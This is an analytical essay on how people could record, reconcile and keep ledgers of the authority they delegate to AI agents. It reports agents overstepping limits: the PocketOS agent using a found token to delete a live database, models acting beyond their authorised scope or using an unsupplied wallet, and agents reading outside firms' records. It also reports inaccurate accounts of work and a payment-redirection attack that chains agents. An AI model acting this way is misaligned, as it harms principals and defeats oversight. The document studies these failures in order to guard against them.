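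The register is long, but its rows are uneven and incomplete. One row covers 19 sections of a law on Aboriginal cultural heritage, including section 76, on objections to the Land Court. Section 76 also has its own row on the same page. If the council withdrew only that separate row, the chief executive would still appear to hold the power. The columns for the date of the resolution and for conditions are blank throughout the opening pages, although the regulation requires the register to include those details.

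The owner's rule has a weakness too, because it relies on her knowing in advance what she would want to be asked. Her courier agent can read every customer's address and phone number. Reading an address isn't a decision, so nobody would think to ask her about it, but she would care a great deal if the list leaked. The ledger should therefore also record any access that could do serious harm if someone misused it, even when the agent decides nothing with it.

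### Instructions that don't divide into entries

This assumes that a principal grants authority in separate pieces, but people often instruct agents in ordinary sentences. Before a fortnight's holiday, the owner might type, "Keep the shop running and don't spend anything silly." This covers stock, refunds, couriers and perhaps a broken window, but "silly" doesn't set a spending limit. Filling in the ledger's fields would mean adding things she never said and leaving out some that she meant.

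*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a software permission such as "files.read" doesn't record the purpose of the task, who may receive the results, which documents matter or when the task is over. According to the paper, there is still no settled way to tie an instruction in ordinary language, the agent's chain of decisions and its final action into one authorisation that software can enforce.

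The best reply is that an entry only has to show which acts with outside effects, such as paying, promising or deleting, the agent may carry out, and how far it may go. For the holiday, the owner could allow stock orders of up to £300 each and £1,500 in total, and refunds of up to £50 each and £400 in total. Anything else would need her approval. She would keep her original sentence in the reason field, and the agent would still use it to choose between candles and lamps. However the agent interpreted "silly", it could not spend more than £1,900.

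This reply works well for money and other things the owner can count. It works less well for the email agent, which can do harm with a careless or cold email that breaks no limit. The owner can restrict the subjects it may write about or read its drafts, but she can't specify tact in a ledger field.

The ledger also needs a rule for casual remarks. If the owner types "use the cheaper supplier", she may mean this order or every order from now on. Software could treat the remark as a one-off approval unless she confirms a new version of the grant. It would then have to ask her which she means, and if it asks often, she may start answering "always" to stop the questions.

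## Authority that no entry records

Even if the owner's ledger accurately records each grant's limit, start date and any exclusions, her agents may be able to do more than the individual entries allow. The extra authority comes from her own habits, from the way grants and accounts combine, and from what other people believe about her agents.

### Recommendations that the principal always accepts

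Since January an AI agent in the firm's accounting software has advised the owner on which shops may buy from her on credit. It reads each application and recommends yes or no, and she clicks to confirm. She left this out of the ledger because the agent only advises. By the end of September she has accepted all 60 of its recommendations. When a florist asks why she refused him, she has to look up the agent's reasons because she did not form her own.

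In tacit delegation, the principal formally keeps a decision, but the agent makes it in effect. One test is whether she would also have accepted the opposite recommendation. If so, the agent decided. A record of acceptances doesn't settle the matter by itself. Another principal might spend ten minutes on each of 60 applications and agree every time because the agent is good at the job. She has delegated nothing, but her record looks the same as that of a principal who would have accepted any recommendation.

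The number of decisions a person has to make affects how they supervise an agent. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "span of control" from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They consider it crucial to find out how many agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, expect people who must confirm every act to grant broad authority just to stop the interruptions. A ledger could at least record that grant, but someone who keeps clicking "accept" without reading gives the agent much the same freedom and leaves no such grant to record.

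### Grants that combine

An agent that may both add suppliers and pay them can pay anyone, even if each grant looks safe by itself. The problem is harder to see when two agents hold the grants. The owner's invoice agent may not add suppliers or change bank details, and it follows that exclusion. But she has also let a contacts agent update the firm's address book from incoming email. In July a fraudster poses as her packaging supplier and emails to say that its bank account has changed. The contacts agent enters the new details in the address book, and the invoice agent uses them to pay a genuine invoice into the fraudster's account. The exclusion was in the invoice agent's entry, so it didn't restrict the contacts agent, whose entry doesn't mention payments.

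Bucci and colleagues attribute such failures to the lack of any check on the combined authority of all active grants when an agent acts. A ledger could support a simpler check if each entry had two more fields, one for what the grant lets an agent change and one for what the agent relies on. The owner could then search for matches, such as "supplier bank details" in the first field for the contacts agent and in the second for the invoice agent. Without those fields she would have to compare the grants with each other, and forty grants make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Even with the fields, she would miss the match if she wrote "address book" in one entry and "bank details" in the other.

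### Agents that call other agents

An agent may also bring in helpers that the principal has never heard of. Suppose the owner's email agent sends letters in French to another company's translation agent. Her log shows only the email agent doing permitted work. Bucci and colleagues call such a helper a "shadow delegate". It can't do more than the agent that called it, but the principal never agreed to its involvement. They don't recommend a total ban on sub-delegation, because agents that can't pass on a narrow part of their authority end up sharing credentials instead. Two agents would then act under one name, making the ledger even less useful.

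A common way to control a chain of agents is the overlap rule, under which a called agent may use only the authority that both it and its caller hold. The World Economic Forum's profile follows this rule. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a hard case for it. A payer asks a bookkeeper agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeper agent asks a banking agent to transfer the money. Only the banking agent needs the power to move money, but if the bookkeeper agent lacks that power, the rule, read literally, blocks every payment. The firm could satisfy the rule by giving the bookkeeper agent access to the bank, but this would add the risk that the rule is meant to reduce.

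Bucci and colleagues would allow an agent to combine the authority it receives with permissions of its own, provided it never passes on more than it holds. The banking agent could then pay, but anyone who tricked the bookkeeper agent could use the banking agent's wider powers.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, calculate the overlap differently. An agent may use a resource only if three conditions hold:

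- A chain of delegation connects the agent to a person who may use the resource.
- The agent is working in an active session whose scope covers the resource.
- The delegation itself covers the resource.

In one example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent has a session in the engineering department's scope, which includes a folder that Bob may view, so the agent may view it too. The agent loses access when the hour ends or when someone removes the session from that scope.

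For the payment, this check would start from the payer's right to spend from the account and then look at the banking agent's session. The bookkeeper agent would have to be a link in the chain but wouldn't need access to the account. That solves the literal version of the problem, but the amount still needs a rule, because Ibrahim and Li leave policy writers to define what counts as narrower authority in each field. It makes sense to measure each party's authority by what it may cause to happen, rather than by what it may do with its own login. If the payer may request up to £500, the bookkeeper agent may pass on requests up to £200 and the banking agent may transfer up to £10,000, the chain can move at most £200. A ledger that covers chains therefore needs separate limits for requesting an act and carrying it out.

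The calculation must also start from the person the agent is currently working for. Suppose one scheduling agent works for both the owner and her bookkeeper, and only the owner may open the payroll folder. The agent has a valid chain back to the owner even while it is working for the bookkeeper, so a check that accepts any permitted person behind the agent would let it open the folder for the bookkeeper.

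Overlap rules control access to systems, but information can also travel inside a request. O'Reilly's article describes a finance assistant with access to customer transactions that asks another agent to summarise them. The summarising agent now works with customer records although nobody granted it access, which the article calls a "ghost permission". If the assistant copies the records into its message, the summarising agent never opens the database, so a check on the database won't detect that it has them. The writer is developing a protocol for delegation between agents and so has a stake in the problem, but the example doesn't depend on the protocol.

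The meaning of an instruction can also change along the chain. The owner asks one agent to clear the old candles, intending it to sell them at a discount. That agent asks the web shop agent to "remove candles", and the web shop agent deletes every candle from the site. Both agents had permission to do what they did. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a delegate carries out without critical thought. They warn that in a long chain of agents with wide zones, small misunderstandings pass quickly from one agent to the next. They want agents to stop and question requests that are technically safe but ambiguous.

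### Credentials that an agent finds

The owner can compare a £500 limit with a bank login that allows £10,000 because she knows about the login. But software may also be able to use credentials that nobody meant to give it. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in late April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A programming agent working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used the token to delete a storage volume that held the live database.

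A ledger entry for that agent might correctly have read "staging only", and a list of the accounts PocketOS had issued to it might have shown the same limit. Neither would have included the token. An agent's technical permission includes every credential in every file it can read, so an accurate list has to start with a search of those files.

An agent can do damage even with access that its user gave it on purpose. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 case in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer changed the system so badly that the machine became unusable. The user had granted the access, but presumably not permission to rebuild the system. The ledger entry for such an agent has to state which changes the agent may make, since "may log in to the computer" permits nearly everything.

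### What outsiders may rely on

A supplier who has never seen the ledger may not know the limits it records on an agent's authority. Agency law separates actual authority, which the principal has given, from apparent authority, which an outsider reasonably believes the agent has. According to Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, an act entirely outside an agent's actual authority can still bind the company if the outsider reasonably believed the agent was authorized. An agent called "Junior Clerk" has much less apparent authority than one called "VP of Procurement", even if both have the same technical limits.

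Suppose the owner's stock agent may place orders of up to £300, but whoever set it up gave it the email signature "Head of Purchasing". It orders lamps for £2,400 from a new supplier, who delivers them. The owner can use the ledger to show that the agent exceeded its limit. The supplier can answer that he dealt with someone who signed as head of purchasing and wrote from the firm's own address, and he may well be entitled to payment. Thoughtworks states that the doctrine of apparent authority applies to AI agents exactly as it does to people. But it sells a framework for managing this risk and cites no court ruling, so the owner faces a serious risk of having to pay the £2,400, though this isn't certain.

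Apparent authority can also continue after the principal withdraws a grant. A supplier who has taken orders from the agent every week for a year has no reason to think its authority ended yesterday. When the principal withdraws authority, she should therefore tell regular suppliers.

A ledger can record what the firm has shown outsiders, such as the agent's title and any disclaimer, but not what they believe. Thoughtworks recommends that the firm's software automatically add a notice to the agent's messages stating that the agent is a digital assistant with limited capacity. Stating the exact limit would be clearer but could raise the price the firm pays, because a supplier who knows that the agent may spend £300 has less reason to offer £250.

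### An agent that goes beyond its grant

An agent may also do things nobody authorised. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back for instructions. In some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

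The company had reason to want some of the persistence behind this behaviour. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping short, and Jain said the two were difficult to balance. The owner would face the same trade-off with her stock agent. If her usual supplier runs out of candles, a less persistent agent gives up, while a more persistent one might open an account with another supplier, something her entry neither allows nor forbids.

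She could adopt the rule that an agent may do only what the ledger lists, but the agent might still break it. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, the earlier model GPT-6 Astra sometimes concluded that an act was out of scope and went ahead anyway, for example because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. OpenAI's safety overview rates GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings come from tests and don't predict how often an invoice agent would break a limit. But the setback with GPT-6.1 shows that a newer model can be worse than its predecessor at staying within scope.

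### Reconciliation

Reconciliation means comparing the recorded grants with the AI's actual technical permissions and actions. The owner could reconcile her June ledger in five steps.

1. She takes from the ledger the version of each entry in force on each day of June.
2. She lists the technical permissions without looking at the ledger. She checks every provider's settings page, the apps connected to her shop and email, the bank's list of logins, and the places where she has saved a card. If she started from the ledger, she would check only the agents she already knew about.
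3. She matches each permission to an entry, and each entry to a permission. For agents that call others, the O'Reilly article advises drawing a map of which agents call which, and with what permissions. Any access that an agent has merely inherited then needs a decision.
4. She collects June's actions from records that the agents don't write themselves, such as the bank statement and the courier's bill, and checks each action against the entry in force that day.
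5. She decides what to do about each mismatch and records the decision under the date on which she made it.

The table gives some invented results.

| What she finds | What the ledger allows | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| The subscription agent uses a card with a £5,000 limit | £60 a renewal | Gives it a prepaid card |
| A chat tool that she tried in February can still read customer orders | No entry | Disconnects it |
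| The courier's website has rejected the agent's password since May | Bookings of up to £40 | Ends the grant, since nobody missed it |
| The refund agent paid a customer £75 on 11 June | £50 a refund, with no separate approval | Asks the provider why the software let it through |

Changing the ledger whenever it disagrees with practice would be quicker, but each reconciliation would then approve whatever the agents had already done. The owner would, for example, raise the refund limit to £75 and add an entry for the chat tool. In Leeds, a judge accepted councillors' conduct as agreement to the scheme of delegation. An owner who treats her agents' conduct as her own agreement loses the record of what she meant to allow.

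Reconciliation works well for excess permissions, forgotten connections and actions above a stated limit, but less well for chains of agents. Bucci and colleagues point out that helper agents may leave no record of the authority under which they acted and may have shut down by the time anyone investigates. Records of authorisation and of actions also tend to be kept in separate systems with no reliable link between them. In one system Bucci and colleagues describe, software signed the permission and the request separately, and an attacker attached a different request to a valid set of permissions. A single signature covering both fixed the flaw.

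A ledger can match an AI's permissions and actions exactly and still include a grant that no longer serves its purpose. If an owner let the AI book couriers for the Christmas rush and never withdrew the permission, then the permission, the entry and the bookings would all still agree in June. The owner would notice the problem only by reading the reason for the grant.

Reconciliation also can't find actions outside the accounts that the principal checks. In June 2026, a model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't supplied and paid for something with it. OpenAI identified the incident in September, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian press report on the company's disclosures. Checking payments from the wallets the testers had issued would have shown nothing wrong. The model's recorded reasoning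 was more useful because it showed that the model had considered whether it had permission, then treated the wallet details as usable because they were public. Such a record can show whether an agent misunderstood its limits or considered them and carried on, but someone has to read it. OpenAI disclosed four June incidents together, three of which it had discovered only in August or September.

People affected by someone else's agent are in a worse position, since their own ledger has no entry for it. Khaleej Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026) reports that AI companies told India's cybersecurity agency about agents that had gone beyond their test tasks and read the business records of Indian organisations. None of those organisations had noticed until the AI companies told them.

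Reconciliation finds no mismatch when delegation is tacit, because the owner's click is recorded beside every credit decision and she had the authority to make those decisions.

### Whether a ledger could record tacit delegation

The obvious measure is how often the principal overturns a recommendation, which her software could count automatically, but the count is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent is wrong. Suppose the credit agent is wrong once in 20 applications. An owner who caught every mistake would have only about a 5% chance of finding nothing to overturn in 60, so 60 acceptances would suggest that she wasn't checking. If the agent is wrong once in 100, the same owner would find nothing to overturn about 55% of the time, so 60 acceptances would be weak evidence that she wasn't checking. She doesn't know the agent's error rate, and she was supposed to learn it by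 reviewing the recommendations.

Nobody can read two years of a shop's accounts in four seconds, so a log full of four-second approvals is good evidence of tacit delegation. A ten-minute approval is poor evidence against it, because the principal may have spent that time on something else.

A better test is for her to decide some applications before she sees the recommendation. Suppose she does this for 20 and agrees with the agent on 14, although she accepts every recommendation she sees first. This suggests that the agent's advice changes her decision in about 30% of cases, though with only 20 applications the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. The result shows that she isn't merely confirming her own decisions, but not that she is wrong to follow the advice, since the agent may be the better judge of credit.

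Her bookkeeper could also insert five deliberately bad recommendations among the real ones. An owner who notices half of all mistakes would miss all five only about 3% of the time. Someone would have to make sure none of the five took effect, and the owner would probably be more careful than usual for a few weeks after learning about the test.

She could then add a line to the ledger, such as "Credit for shops: agent recommends, owner decides; accepted 60 of 60, agreed on 14 of 20 when she decided first". The entry should be labelled as a measurement, not a grant. She can give the agent real authority with a limit, perhaps credit of up to £500 for each shop, or change how she reviews its advice. The software shouldn't turn a long run of acceptances into a standing grant, because she could then lose a decision merely by agreeing too often.

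None of these measures covers an agent that chooses what the principal sees. If the stock agent finds 30 possible lamp suppliers and shows her three, she may never learn about the other 27, even if she rejects its favourite every time.

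## Who keeps the ledger

To reconcile her June ledger, the small firm's owner had to check with her bank and every provider that holds one of her grants. Her bookkeeper has a similar problem. An agent on the bookkeeper's phone orders groceries, another in her banking app moves spare money into savings, and at work she sets up agents that act for her employer. Each company can show its customer the permissions it holds, but none has to tell her about permissions held by the others.

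Financial regulators have met this problem before, with people whose savings sit with many companies. Their solutions differ mainly in who does the collecting.

### India's consolidated account statement

India's consolidated account statement shows an investor's holdings and recent transactions in one document, even if she holds shares through two brokers and units in four mutual funds. NSDL's *FAQs on CAS* traces the statement to the interim budget of 2014, which called for a single record of each individual's financial assets. NSDL and CDSL are the country's two depositories, which hold securities in electronic form. The markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), sets the rules under acts of 1992 and 1996, according to NSDL's *SEBI Circular on Dispatch of Consolidated Account Statement (CAS) for all securities* (2024), so fund companies can't simply decline to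 take part.

Fund companies, or the registrars that keep their records, send the depositories their investors' Permanent Account Numbers, which the tax authorities issue. The depositories match these numbers against those of their own account holders. If an investor has accounts at both depositories, the one where she first opened an account compiles the statement unless she chooses the other. If she has mutual funds but no securities account, the fund companies or registrars send the statement themselves, according to StockHolding's *Consolidated account statement*.

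SEBI also sets the timetable, most recently in *Revised timelines for issuance of Consolidated Account Statement (CAS) by Depositories* (2025). As RegAlert (2025) summarises it, fund companies must deliver each month's data by the fifth of the next month. The depositories must email statements by the twelfth and post paper ones by the fifteenth. Investors who bought or sold anything in a month get a statement the following month. Others get one every half-year, showing their holdings at the end of March or September.

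Statements have gone out by email by default since August 2024, and every quarter the depository texts investors the email address it is using. A delegation ledger should include the same precaution, because someone who receives no statement can't otherwise tell whether it went to a dead address or there was no activity that month.

The matching can leave gaps. *Consolidated Account Statement (CAS)*, from the mutual fund industry association AMFI, explains that the statement combines only accounts with identical holders. An investor who owns one fund alone and another jointly with her husband would therefore not see both in the same statement. SEBI's *Consolidated Account Statement* says she must also give her broker her tax number to get a statement. AMFI's list of common questions includes what to do when some portfolios are missing.

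NSDL gives investors an email address and a postal address for reporting discrepancies. But it compiles the fund figures from other companies' records, so presumably only the fund company can correct a wrong number of units. Investors change their address through the firm where they have their securities account. A delegation ledger built the same way would need to show who supplied each entry so that the owner would know whom to ask for a correction.

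More than ten years after the budget speech, the statement still does not cover all financial assets. It covers securities and funds, and in 2023 the pension regulator added a way to include National Pension System accounts (Kaur, *Integration of NPS SoT in CAS*).

A statement of AI grants would lack most of what makes an investment statement work. No single number identifies the owner to all her providers, and she may have signed up with three different email addresses. Shares and fund units come in standard quantities, but what one provider calls "manage orders" another may call "purchasing assistant". An investor will probably complain about a missing holding because it makes her look poorer than she is. If a statement of grants left out the owner's discount agent, she would see a slightly shorter list and have no reason to query it.

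### Dashboards for pensions, bank access and identity

The UK's pensions dashboards will leave savers' data with their pension schemes. A saver will prove her identity online, and the system will prompt each connected scheme to search its own records for her. The Pension Schemes Act 2021 and regulations from 2022 provide the legal basis. Schemes must connect, and Stone, in *Pensions dashboards are schemes ready for the next step*, a blog post for the Pensions Regulator, promises "a robust enforcement approach" to wilful or reckless failure.

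Building the system has taken far longer than planned. George Osborne, then chancellor, announced it in 2016 for launch in 2019, according to Eastern Eye's *UK pensions dashboard finally gets a launch date*. The deadline for schemes to connect passed on 31 October 2026, and the government now expects the public service to open in summer 2027. The programme's estimated cost rose from £235 million in 2020 to £289 million in 2023. LBC's *Pensions dashboard expected to launch in summer 2027, says minister* reports that more than 2,400 schemes and providers have connected some 75 million records. The estimated cost is therefore about £4 a record, excluding what the schemes spent on their own systems.

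Coverage will be high but incomplete. A&O Shearman's *UK Pensions* (2026) reports that in October the programme's head expected 96% of the records covered by the law to be connected by the deadline, with the rest to follow. A later issue of the bulletin notes that schemes with fewer than 100 relevant members don't have to connect. Connecting doesn't guarantee a match. Burges Salmon's *Pensions dashboards update April 2026* (2026) reports that the regulator found many schemes still improving the data they use to identify people, with significant work left on pension values.

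One reason for the effort is that people lose track of pensions. LBC cites research estimating that more than three million UK pension pots, worth about £6,000 each on average, are "lost", meaning the provider cannot contact the owner. Forgotten permissions given to AI are easier to deal with in this respect, because the accounting provider could remind the firm's owner of them when she logs in.

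Bank customers in the UK can already see which outside companies have access to their accounts and switch that access off. This grew out of a 2017 order by the competition authority that made the nine largest banks open their systems to other firms. The industry's standards call for one dashboard at the bank and another at the company that has access. In 2023 the European Commission proposed that every bank in the EU offer such a dashboard and keep withdrawn and expired permissions on view for two years. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the law in November 2025, but the requirement did not yet apply to banks in late 2026.

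A bank's dashboard with that history would come close to a ledger for that bank. It would still miss an agent that logs in with the customer's own password, and a customer with three banks would have three dashboards.

The EU's digital identity wallet covers more kinds of organisation. It is a phone app for storing documents such as an identity card or driving licence and showing them to, say, a bank or a public office. A 2024 EU regulation requires the wallet to include a dashboard with an up-to-date list of the organisations the user has connected with and the data exchanged. The dashboard must also let her ask an organisation to erase her data, or report the organisation to the data protection authority.

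*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2979* (2024) requires the wallet app to log every transaction, including those that fail, with the date, the organisation's name and the types of data involved. The user can export the log. The wallet's provider may read it only if the service requires this and the user has explicitly agreed in advance. The digital rights group epicenter.works complains that the detailed rules include no common technical method for erasure requests and complaints, which leaves each country to arrange its own, probably by email.

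Each EU member state had to provide a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026, and certain private companies must accept wallets a year later, according to Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026). Using a wallet is voluntary. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 states would miss the deadline. A month later, El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) named Italy, Greece and Denmark as the three that said they could meet it, and attributed some of the delay to the Commission's repeated changes to the technical framework.

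*EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that by early December a Latvian official thought practically no country would be on time. No national wallet was yet on the Commission's list of certified wallets, and an industry executive said in Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* that formal certification could take until late 2027.

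The dashboard records what the user has shown to whom, so it is closer to an action log than a ledger. But the wallet might also hold grants. *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) describes a signed statement in the wallet, such as "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y", that a shop could verify.

A limit on the total would be hard to enforce under the wallet's privacy rules. The issuer of such a statement isn't allowed to learn where the user presents it unless she explicitly agrees, so it can't add up what the agent has spent at different shops. The rule makes sense for someone proving her age to a website, but a user who wanted a limit on her total would have to choose somebody to see all her spending.

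### What an append-only log guarantees

A ledger is more useful as evidence if nobody can secretly rewrite it, whoever keeps it. The wallet regulation gives legal weight to one kind, the "qualified electronic ledger", which approved providers run. Such a ledger must establish where each record came from, put the records in one chronological order and make any later change immediately detectable. The law then presumes that the order is accurate and the records are intact.

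This would help the owner in her dispute over the £2,400 of lamps. If her only evidence of the stock agent's £300 limit is her own spreadsheet, the supplier can suggest that she typed it in after the lamps arrived. An entry from the previous July in a qualified ledger would show that the limit came first, though she might still have to pay.

The requirements don't cover completeness. If the web shop never reports the discount agent, the ledger still passes every integrity check. A false entry, such as a £5,000 limit recorded as £500, also stays as written until a new entry corrects it.

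Even if each entry in a log contains a hash of the one before, whoever runs the log can still remove the latest entries, because nothing after them refers to them, or show the owner one history and her bank another. The owner can detect missing entries if she saves the newest hash every week, and a second history if she compares that hash with the bank's copy.

If each provider numbered the grants it recorded for a customer, a list that ran 1, 2, 4 would show that one was missing. But a provider would number only what it considered a grant, so a web shop that thinks of its discount agent as a feature may leave the agent's authority off the list.

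### Receipts from the services where agents act

In most systems the agent's own software writes the record of what the agent did. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, points out that a compromised or faulty agent can therefore omit, alter or fabricate entries, and the company running it has no independent way to find out. He proposes that the service receiving a request should attest to the record instead. For the owner's stock agent, the supplier's own system would provide a record of each order.

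Loosemore (2026), a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, would send that evidence to the person as well. *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore's briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, says that when an agent asks for something consequential, the service should check the digital signature of whoever runs the agent. It should also check that the person's permission covers this exact action and that nobody has cancelled it. Then it should apply its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh "are you sure?" to the person. If the request passes, the service acts and issues a receipt, so that the person can "see, stop and challenge" what the agent did in her name. If the request fails, the service refuses and gives a reason.

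Suppose the bookkeeper's grocery agent orders £140 of food when she has allowed £80 a week. She would find out that evening from the supermarket's receipt, whatever the agent reported. If the receipt also showed the permission the supermarket had accepted, she could see whether the agent had exceeded its limit or she had mistyped it.

Agents that work inside the customer's own browser or app might not identify themselves as agents. Loosemore therefore wants services to give each action limits, a receipt and a way to undo it, whoever performs it. This is the strongest part of the proposal, because a supermarket can send a receipt for a £140 order without knowing whether a person or an agent placed it.

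Receipts have to go somewhere the agent doesn't control. The owner's email agent has access to her inbox, so if it were hijacked, it could delete a receipt before she saw it. A text message or a notification in a separate app would be safer.

A receipt can also reveal a lot about someone. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), an individual's draft on the IETF's website, proposes receipts that record which tool the agent used, the decision and the time, but not the contents of the request. This would protect the bookkeeper's privacy if she ordered medicine. But if the receipt also left out the amount, she couldn't use it to check a spending limit.

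Even perfect receipts would not be a ledger because they, like an action log, leave out authority that an agent hasn't used yet. Services could partly fix this by also sending a receipt when they first store a permission. Loosemore himself doesn't know whether an approach that shows promise in payments will work for benefits, health or housing.

### Comparing the possible keepers

The keeper is whoever writes, stores and corrects the ledger. Nobody has tried the six options side by side for grants of authority to AI, so the judgements in the table are based on the designs and institutions described so far.

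| Keeper | Completeness | Reason to misreport | Privacy | Security | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The principal | Misses grants she has forgotten or never noticed | May want to change a limit after a bad payment | Nobody else need see it | Depends on her own devices | Her time |
| An AI provider | Good for its own agents, nothing on others | Gains from wide grants and may not count defaults | It has most of the data already | A breach could reach the agent and its record together | Low |
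| The services where agents act | Only what happens there, and not always who did it | Has an interest in any dispute over an order | Each sees only its own part | No single store to rob | Moderate for each service |
| An independent consolidator | As good as the reports it receives | Small, unless it also sells agents or data | One company sees everything | One attractive target | Somebody has to pay it |
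| A public body | High if the law forces companies to report | Small | The state could see what people delegate | One attractive target | High, and slow to build |
| The agent | What it believes it may do | A faulty or hijacked agent can invent or omit | No worse than using the agent | Worst, since one attack corrupts both | Almost nothing |

Only the principal knows what authority she meant to give. The web shop can show that an agent sends discount codes, but not whether she wanted it to. So she has to confirm the ledger's entries, even if someone else writes them. If she had to write them all herself, she would forget some again, as she did when she left three grants off her first mental list.

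AI providers are the obvious source of the first draft, since they hold the settings. Even an honest provider would be a poor sole keeper, because it cannot see the owner's other systems. The accounting provider, for example, cannot see the email program. Providers' commercial interest may affect their wording more than their facts. A provider is unlikely to hide a £500 limit, but it might list the discount agent under "smart promotions" without explaining that the agent has authority to give away the owner's money.

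The services can confirm what the providers report, but they may compete with those providers. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, claiming that its Comet agent improperly accessed customers' accounts and disguised automated browsing as human activity. Perplexity disputes this. Rida notes that Amazon is testing its own shopping assistants. If a shop that sells its own assistant also kept the official list of what other companies' assistants may do there, customers would have reason to worry that it would treat those assistants unfairly.

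An independent consolidator would combine records from many providers, as India's depositories do for investors' holdings. The depositories were well placed to do this because they already held investors' securities and fund companies had to send them the remaining records. A start-up asking AI providers for records of the authority their customers had granted would have neither advantage. Its list would also be useful to fraudsters, since someone who knew that an owner's invoice agent pays up to £500 without asking could send a false invoice for £490.

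The damage from a breach would depend on what the consolidator could do as well as what it could see. If it could only read grants, an attacker would learn the limits but couldn't change them. If it could also withdraw grants, the owner could stop all her agents from one screen. An attacker could do the same, but that would be a nuisance and probably not a catastrophe. The consolidator should never be able to create a grant or raise a limit.

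The biggest obstacle is that no provider has to report. A public body could require reporting without holding the data itself. The UK's pension schemes will keep their own records and search them on request, and the EU's wallet rules make each state responsible for providing an app whose log its provider normally can't read. A government could likewise require AI providers to send each customer a record of the authority she has granted, in a standard format, and let her choose where it goes. But connecting the pension schemes took ten years, even though they change slowly, and AI providers might change their products several times before the regulations were ready.

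The agent should not keep the ledger, for the reason Figuera gives, but it can help check it. Once a month the owner could ask each agent what it believes it is allowed to do and compare the answer with her entries. If the stock agent thinks it is allowed to order candles, which she has stopped selling, she has found a misunderstanding before it costs her anything. A matching answer proves much less, since an agent can describe its limits correctly and still ignore them.

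The best arrangement is probably for providers to report each grant when it starts or changes, and for services to confirm how agents use it. These entries would go to a ledger that the principal controls and corrects. If she doesn't want to run the ledger herself, she could appoint a consolidator and later switch to another without losing her history. This would work only if providers agreed to report or a law required them to.

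### Households and firms

A firm can get much of this without new law. Its contracts can require providers to export every grant in a usable form and announce new defaults before they take effect. It can also forbid staff to connect agents outside the company's login system, and discipline those who do. In a larger company, whoever makes most of the grants should not also keep the ledger, for the same reason that many firms don't let one employee both add a supplier and pay it.

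The owner's firm is too small for that, and a software company is unlikely to negotiate its contract with her. Her accountant would be a sensible keeper, since he already sees the firm's bank statements and has professional duties of confidentiality. He has little stake in how many agents she uses, and his fee for an hour a month is easier to justify than a new subscription. He could confirm the limits, but she would still have to supply the reasons for them.

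The bookkeeper at home has no contracts department or accountant, and hardly anyone will record a grocery order in a spreadsheet, so a household ledger will exist only if the reports arrive automatically. Her bank is the most plausible keeper in the short term, because regulations already require it to identify her and it sees the payments. But it wouldn't see an agent that answers her messages or books her doctor's appointments, and she may not want it to.

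A household ledger raises a privacy problem that a firm's ledger mostly doesn't. A shared list of what agents may buy could show one partner that the other has a standing order for medication or is saving money to leave. India's rule separating joint accounts from individual ones would be a good default for households, though it is inconvenient for investors. Each adult would have a separate ledger, and grants on a joint account would appear in both.

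The authority the bookkeeper grants at work needs the same care. When she let an agent give late-paying customers another 30 days, she was acting for the firm, which was the principal. That entry belongs in the firm's ledger, under her name. If it were in her personal ledger, the firm would lose track of the agent when she changed jobs, and the agent would keep giving customers more time to pay.

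## Whether principals consult such records

No published study appears to have examined whether people consult a record of the standing authority they have given to AI agents. So few of these records exist that researchers would struggle to find anyone to observe. The nearest evidence is about how people review which apps may use their Google accounts, log in to check their money, and answer an agent's requests for permission.

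Better comparisons may become available. Nobody can measure the use of the UK's pensions dashboards until they open to the public, but a UK bank could already count how many customers open the page listing the companies that can access their accounts. That count would be more useful to the designer of a ledger than a survey of what people intend to do.

A ledger protects a principal from an unwanted grant only if she gets through four stages. The table shows these stages for the small firm's discount agent, which came switched on in a software update.

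| Stage | What the owner has to do | How she might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Open the ledger | She forgets that she has one |
| Understanding | Realise that the agent gives away the firm's money | The entry is headed "smart promotions" |
| Noticing | See that she never chose this | She skims the list and misses it |
| Withdrawing | Switch off the agent in the web shop | She plans to do it on Friday and forgets |

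Most studies cover only one or two of these stages, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next.

### Opening the record

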